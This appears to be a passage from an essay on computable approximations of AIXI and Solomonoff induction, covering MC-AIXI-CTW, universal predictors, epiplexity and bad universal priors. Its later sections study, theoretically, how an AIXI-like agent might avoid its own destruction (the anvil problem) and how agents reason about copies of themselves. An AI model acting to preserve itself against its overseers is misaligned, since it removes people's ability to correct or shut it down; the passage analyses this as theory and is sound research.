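In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a working agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, by replacing both uncomputable parts of AIXI. The agent replaces the mixture of environments with context tree weighting (CTW), which mixes models in which the next bit depends on the bits just before it, with the number of those bits varying by context. There are 458,330 such models with a memory of up to five bits, but they share so many parts that CTW can compute the exact mixture over all of them by updating six tree nodes per bit. The agent replaces the full search through future actions and percepts with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of possible futures and concentrates on the actions that look promising.

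Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, list tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and simplified poker among the games that approximations of AIXI have learned from scratch. MC-AIXI-CTW came close to the best possible average reward in the smaller games but played Pac-Man imperfectly. More simulations bring its choices closer to the best ones under its own model, but they don't bring it closer to AIXI, because the model stays the same. CTW's hypotheses are essentially the restricted laws that Carnap proposed in reply to Putnam, so no context tree of fixed depth can learn Putnam's law about prime-numbered positions.

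### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues kept a universal programming language but limited the programs' resources. They generated random programs, ran them, and trained neural networks to predict the outputs symbol by symbol. If sequences come from a mixture, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the mixture itself. A universal machine that runs random programs produces sequences with exactly the probabilities of M, so training does the averaging over programs in advance and stores the result in the network's weights.

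Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of programs written in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions. Each program was limited to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols, and each network was trained on 64 million sequences. As the limits on program length, steps and output grow, the distribution of the outputs approaches Solomonoff's prior M from below. The network's predictions approach M too only if the network can represent that distribution and training finds the right weights, assumptions the researchers call unrealistic.

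M cannot be computed, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper bound on M's loss, based on the length of the program behind each sequence after removing redundant instructions. All the networks had lower loss than this bound, which the researchers describe as rather loose, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. Data from random context trees allow a stricter comparison, because CTW is the optimal predictor for them. The largest Transformer matched CTW after training on such data. But Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed on sequences of 1,024, which LSTMs, an older type of network, handled better. Transformers trained on the random programs gained a little accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks they had not trained on, such as reversing strings.

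A predictor can have an average loss close to the ideal and still predict poorly in some environments. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total loss, averaged over the environments in the mixture, is at most η bits above the mixture's own. Its extra squared error, averaged in the same way, is also of order η, but in a single environment with weight w the extra error can be of order η/w.

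Li and Teng's construction uses an environment that always produces the same sequence. Suppose the mixture gives both this environment and the opening of its sequence a probability of about 2^(−30). The altered predictor matches the mixture except that, after this opening, it gives each bit a probability of 1/2 for the next million bits. Because the opening is so rare, the change raises the average loss by only about 0.001 bits. In that environment, though, the altered predictor loses a million bits, while the exact mixture's regret is at most about 30. Li and Teng prove that the worst case reaches this order for infinitely many computable environments. A low average loss therefore cannot rule out such failures, though the theorem doesn't show that training produces them.

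Random programs are also a wasteful source of training data. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) sampled 164 million of them and looked for five kinds of familiar mathematical sequence, including Fibonacci and geometric sequences. They found only arithmetic ones. In their system, a network called the generator writes the programs and learns which ones are useful to a second network, the predictor, which predicts the outputs. The generator's reward is high when training on an output would push the predictor's weights further in the direction they have recently been moving. Rewarding outputs that are hard to predict would not work, because adding random bytes makes any sequence hard to predict. The generator produced Fibonacci sequences by round 512 of training, while random sampling would be expected to need more than 53,000 rounds.

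The predictor never trained on natural data, but its loss on text, images, speech and music fell predictably as computing power increased. This extends an earlier result. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) had obtained such transfer from randomly generated data, without a generator that learns. In Cowsik and colleagues' comparison, a predictor trained on programs from a fixed Solomonoff-style prior improved much more slowly. It also had little ability to learn a new task from examples in its input, whereas the self-play predictor reached almost 100% on tasks such as reversing a string.

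All of their networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used natural text and DNA to choose the training settings, though not to train the weights. Training on artificial grammars still gave better results on text and code. The method makes faster progress but loses its link to the ideal. A penalty keeps the generator near a fixed prior that favours short programs, but its output no longer follows that prior, and there is no proof that the predictor converges to M.

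### Searching for short programs directly

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system built to solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. AlexNot looks for programs that compress the examples well, using an evolutionary search guided by hand-written pattern-matchers for concepts such as movement and counting. It outputs a set of weighted answers, a small-scale version of Solomonoff's mixture over programs.

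AlexNot solves 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger compare this with the top three entries in the 2025 competition, which scored about the same on a different, private set of tasks at more than 5,000 times the cost. AlexNot combined with the winning neural entry scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The leading language models score far higher than either figure, at a much greater cost per task, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* states that humans can solve all of the tasks. AlexNot shows that compression can guide a search that uses little computation when the language already contains the right concepts. It is not guaranteed to find the shortest program, even in its own language.

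CompressARC, the system in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, also relies on compression but replaces the search through programs with gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network. It trains a new network for each puzzle, using only that puzzle as data. It solved 20% of the evaluation set of the first, easier version of ARC-AGI, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle.

### Epiplexity

All these methods approximate an ideal observer with unlimited computing time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead define information for an observer whose time is limited from the start. Consider a random source X, such as a process that generates datasets, and all programs P that can both sample from a distribution and compute its probabilities within T steps. Let P* be the program that minimises the expected length of a two-part code,

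|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of X, the amount of structure that the observer can learn. The second term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this observer.

A pseudorandom generator shows why K cannot make this distinction. Suppose a generator stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The K of any output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator's code, perhaps a few thousand bits in all, so by this measure the output is extremely regular. Yet an observer who doesn't know the seed can predict the next bit hardly better than by tossing a coin. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, a secure generator's output has time-bounded entropy of almost its full length and almost constant epiplexity. This is because a fast model that compressed the outputs noticeably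 would also be a fast test for telling them apart from random strings, and a secure generator, by definition, passes every such test. The result assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

Limiting the running time of the programs that define K would not solve the problem, because the generator runs quickly once it has the seed. The hard part is finding the seed, and K does not count the computation needed to find it. Epiplexity avoids the problem because the model has to assign probabilities to outputs from all possible seeds, and cannot contain the one seed that produced the data.

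Nobody can search all programs for P* in practice, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks to estimate epiplexity. The simpler of their two methods adds up the gap between the training loss and its final value over the course of training. The total is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for trivial data, because it falls at once. This method is heuristic and typically gives values several times higher than their more rigorous one, but the two usually rank datasets similarly.

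They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of on-or-off cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one, and K is nearly the same for all of them. The networks had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. With rule 15, whose patterns are periodic, they quickly learned to predict almost perfectly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. With rule 30 they made no progress, which means high entropy and almost no epiplexity. With rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly during training, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

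## What an uncomputable ideal can and cannot say about real AI agents

Every computable method falls short of the ideal in some respect, and it is tempting to infer that machines must fall short of general intelligence too. The argument would run as follows:

1. The most intelligent possible agent is AIXI.
2. No computer can run AIXI.
3. So no computer can be generally intelligent.

The first premise relies on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed. It scores a policy π by its expected reward V_ν(π) in each computable environment ν, and gives simpler environments more weight:

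Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V_ν(π), over all environments ν.

AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, and Leike and Hutter proved that it is uncomputable. This would rule out general intelligence in machines only if general intelligence required the highest score. *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Humans don't need AIXI's score to do that, and if brains are computable, humans face the same limit as machines.

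A defender could deny that brains are computable. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new and possibly uncomputable physics. Even if he is right, the conclusion needs the further claim that this physics lets people do some things better than any program can. The argument would then depend on a claim about brains and no longer on AIXI.

Uncomputability does not even keep programs away from the top of the scale. Suppose that rewards after step 1,000 carry less than 1% of the total weight, and imagine a table that lists AIXI's action for every history up to that step. With finitely many actions and percepts the table is finite, so some program contains it, and that program scores within 0.01 of AIXI. Nobody could build such a table, and no single program can produce the right one for every number of steps, since it would then compute AIXI. But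 the obstacle is the size of the table and the difficulty of finding it, not a ceiling on the score. (Leike and Hutter's result that some near-optimal agents cannot be computable concerns agents that stay near the best value after every history, whereas Υ counts expected reward only from the start.)

Proving that no program can solve every case of a problem does not settle whether a program can solve a particular case. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Yet on November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof passed the proof checker Lean, and Gil Kalai (November 2026) discusses it in "The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...". *From AGI to ASI* lists the halting problem and Gödel's theorem among the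 limits on any superintelligence, along with the speed of light and the energy cost of computing. It adds that it is hard to infer from such limits whether a machine could cure ageing or simulate a human brain.

### The ideal as a gold standard

Solomonoff thought the ideal was useful despite being uncomputable. In 1997 he wrote that algorithmic probability "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". The argument is that the Solomonoff prior M gives designers a target if its regret against each computable predictor has a fixed limit and computable methods can come closer to M as their resources grow. *From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote, compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't directly yield a recipe for a modern engine. According to the paper, training a huge network to predict internet data can count as a resource-limited approximation of universal compression.

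The second premise requires the ideal to be at least limit computable, as M's predictions and some ε-optimal versions of AIXI are. But Sterkenburg points out that anyone who uses a limit-computable predictor must at some point stop waiting and act on the current estimate. If a program can decide when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, the method is unattainable after all.

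Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* describes a different problem, which comes from combining two standard defences. Critics object that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary. After ten zeros, the prior based on one machine may make another zero more likely, while the prior based on a different machine, where the program for "ten zeros, then ones" is shorter than the program for all zeros, makes a one more likely. Defenders usually reply that the priors' predictions converge with probability 1 as data accumulate. This follows from a standard theorem, because each Solomonoff prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. Critics also object that no one can compute these priors, and defenders usually reply that we can approximate them.

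The approximations, however, need not converge with one another. By Putnam's argument, any computable predictor gives probability zero to some endless computable sequence, and another computable predictor may give that sequence a positive probability. For example, one predictor might treat every bit as a fair coin toss, while another puts half its weight on an endless run of zeros and half on fair tosses. If zeros keep coming, the first gives the next zero a probability of 1/2 forever, while the second approaches certainty. Their predictions move further apart as they share more evidence, even though the second predictor gave the endless run of zeros a probability of 1/2 from the start.

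One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but this would exclude some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid. Neth credits a referee with another reply, that the approximations are only tools for calculating and the agent's real probabilities are still those of the uncomputable prior. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold such a prior, since it can plausibly represent and act on only a computable one. That answer depends on what makes a prior an agent's own, which Neth leaves open. For an engineer, however, only the computed predictions affect what the system does, and those predictions may never agree.

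Sterkenburg goes further and argues that any computable method can count as "approximating the ideal", however badly it predicts. For any such method, we can design a universal machine that runs only that method within a given limit on time and program length, and on that machine the method approximates Solomonoff induction. The advice to approximate the ideal then means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. To say which approximation is better in the short run, we need a reason to prefer one machine or one bias over another, and M's guarantees don't provide one.

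### Putting background knowledge into the machine

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an answer to the problem of choosing a machine. They first explain why some bias is unavoidable. Suppose an unknown function maps each number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and we have seen it map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Of the 19^16 functions that fit, exactly one nineteenth give each possible value at 0. So the natural guess that 0 maps to 0 needs a preference that the data did not supply. Experience with earlier functions doesn't remove the difficulty, because going from old problems to a new one is itself a prediction of the same kind.

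They propose to favour programs that are short given everything the user already has, such as software, datasets and a snapshot of the web. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can fetch it. If a better programming language exists and the user has access to it, a short program can fetch that too. Write q for this store of information and M^q for the Solomonoff prior on a machine that can read it. For any predictor with code p and any data x, they prove that

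(log loss of M^q on x) − (log loss of p on x) ≤ I(p : x) + c,

where I(p : x) = log₂ (M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)) is the number of bits by which the ideal predictor's loss on x falls when it can read p as well as q. The constant c depends only on the universal machine. The proof is short. With access to p, a fixed program can run p, so the ideal predictor that reads both p and q does at most a constant number of bits worse than p itself. Any further loss by M^q comes from lacking p.

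A rival predictor whose code contains 1,000 bits of answers to a test may beat M^q by about 1,000 bits. Adding a billion random bits unrelated to the data would give it almost no further advantage, though an older bound, based on the complexity of the rival's code, would have allowed an advantage of a billion bits. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data, even using random bits, so nobody can invent a predictor that beats M^q by much without already having such information.

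This reduces the dependence on the machine but does not remove it. On a perverse machine, c can still be large compared with a short sequence, although Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can choose a machine that keeps the constants small. The more serious gap is computing time. They set aside the trade-off between time and data, and M^q has unlimited time to search. In a footnote they remark that with infinite computation perhaps even Plato could have discovered the Transformer. The theorem therefore leaves out the large amount of research that such discoveries take in practice. A rival with no extra information can beat any real approximation of M^q by having a better algorithm. The researchers accept that any computable predictor can have unlimited regret against another that takes about as long to run, and they recommend aiming for their bound at least where a general system has far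 more computing power than its specialised rivals. The theorem limits what unlimited computation can extract from given information, but it does not rank two methods that we can actually run, which is the guidance Sterkenburg found missing.

### Simplicity bias in ordinary networks

Whether neural networks already resemble the ideal is partly an empirical question. Sterkenburg examines an experiment from Chris Mingard and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied fully connected networks that compute Boolean functions, which take several yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no output. They set the weights at random many times, without training the networks, and recorded how often each function f appeared. The frequencies tracked 2^(−K̃(f)), where K̃ is a complexity measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which saves space by exploiting repeated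 patterns. A function ten bits simpler by this measure was roughly a thousand times as likely. Changing how the random weights were drawn had little effect.

Mingard and colleagues treat K̃ as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity and see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, since both allow every hypothesis and strongly favour simple ones. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be significant but objects to the comparison. Lempel-Ziv compression is one computable code among many, and it misses some regularities, such as those in the digits of π. The experiment identifies a particular bias. The useful next step is to ask which kinds of data suit that bias, and calling it an approximation of the universal prior does not answer this. I find this convincing as an objection to the explanation of generalisation, but it does not undermine the measurement.

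Some theoretical evidence supports a link. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, in wide networks, a disproportionately large share of the possible weights produce functions that a much narrower network can also compute. They say it is not yet known whether this bias extends to short programs in general, or what it implies for the optimisers used in practice.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, approach the link from the side of the ideal. They consider Bayesian learning, which averages a model's predictions over all settings of its parameters, weighted by how well each fits the data. For every model that meets certain computability conditions, they construct one program that picks parameters at random, in finer and finer detail, and generates data from them. The probability it gives to any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability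 from the Bayesian average. Since M includes this program, M's loss on n data points is, under further standard conditions, at most

(loss of the best parameters) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded as n grows.

Here λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that depends on the model's geometry. In well-behaved models λ equals half the number of parameters, and more generally it serves as an effective parameter count. With λ = 50 and a million data points, the λ term is about 1,000 bits. The bound shows only that M does at least about as well as Bayesian learning with the model. It doesn't show that trained networks approximate M, because M may do far better and because the theorem concerns averaging over parameters, not the weights that ordinary training finds.

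### Forecasting agents from AIXI

Ebtekar and colleagues also expect models such as AIXI to help us anticipate how future agents will behave and identify safety risks in advance. This assumes that agents act more like AIXI as they become more capable, and that we can work out how AIXI acts from its definition. The second assumption becomes doubtful once the world contains AIXI itself.

AIXI's mixture includes only lower semicomputable environments, but AIXI's own policy is not lower semicomputable. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an environment containing another AIXI is therefore missing from the mixture. The theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth then no longer applies, so two AIXIs that meet may never learn to predict each other. Adding the missing policy to the mixture does not solve the problem, because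 if agent 1 adds agent 2's policy, agent 1's best policy may change. Agent 2 must then add that new policy, which may change its own best policy, and so on.

AIXI's separation from its world also affects self-preservation. In a thought experiment called the anvil problem, an agent like AIXI can drop an anvil on the computer that runs it. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will choose the best action at every later step, so none of its hypotheses include the anvil changing how the agent chooses. The mixture does include environments that stop producing percepts, or ignore the agent's actions, once the anvil falls. The agent loses all or most of its later rewards in those environments, so AIXI would avoid the anvil if they had enough weight. But the history of an agent that has never been destroyed fits equally well with environments in which anvils are harmless. To avoid the anvil, the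 agent would have to generalise from lesser damage, such as a broken camera, or start with a prior that happens to favour the right hypothesis.

One repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the same device. A program can query the oracle about whether its own chance of printing 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Either answer from an ordinary oracle would then be wrong. A reflective oracle may answer at random when the chance is exactly one half, so it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, and no answer is wrong. Researchers have used such an oracle to define a class of environments that includes other agents reasoning about the same class. Meulemans and colleagues note that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so this repair need not make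 the ideal impossible to approximate.

These agents still treat their own policy as separate from the world. Meulemans and colleagues remove that separation by having the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts, using a mixture over whole universes that contain the agent. The agent's choices then become evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. A classical player facing an exact copy of itself defects, because defecting scores higher whatever the copy does. The embedded agent reasons that the copy will make the same choice, so it compares 3 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

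The repair therefore changes the forecast. It also depends on the choice of decision rule, since the agent could instead count only the causal effects of its actions and ignore what they reveal about its copy. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it allows new ways to cooperate and partly because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. Anyone who forecasts that advanced agents will or won't cooperate with their copies has to defend a decision rule as well as a universal prior.

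### How the machine shapes the conduct

Even when AIXI is the only agent in a computable world, its behavior depends on the choice of universal machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem, and they construct universal machines that make it behave absurdly.

One example is the indifference prior. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and cares only about the first m steps. The machine reads m extra bits at the start of each program and flips the agent's action at step t if the t-th of these bits is 1. Since all patterns of flips are equally likely, the probabilities of the percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions, and every policy is optimal. Leike notes that the construction fails if we keep the machine fixed and lengthen the agent's horizon.

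The dogmatic prior works over an endless horizon too, and can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. To make AIXI always do nothing, for example, the prior can give 99% of the weight to an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture until the agent acts, and then never gives reward again. The ordinary mixture gets the other 1%. Both predict the same percepts while the agent does nothing, so no observation can change the weights. If total reward is capped at 1, acting is worth at most 0.01, so AIXI does nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, and never finds out that acting would have been safe. A third construction, the Gödel prior, keeps the computable variant AIXItl from taking any action.

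A poorly chosen universal Turing machine adds only a fixed number of bits to a predictor's total loss, because new data keep correcting the bias. An agent's bias may persist, because the agent may avoid the action that would correct it. Leike and Hutter show that the intelligence score Υ also depends on the machine. An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine. So the first premise of the impossibility argument, that AIXI is the most intelligent agent, holds only if the same machine defines both the agent and the score.

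Adding a rule that makes the agent explore can reduce the problem, but the forecast then depends on the rule. One could also require a natural machine, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* reports no answer in sight on which machines are natural. Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem does not help, because it limits the loss on percepts the agent actually receives, and a dogmatic AIXI can predict those as well as any other.
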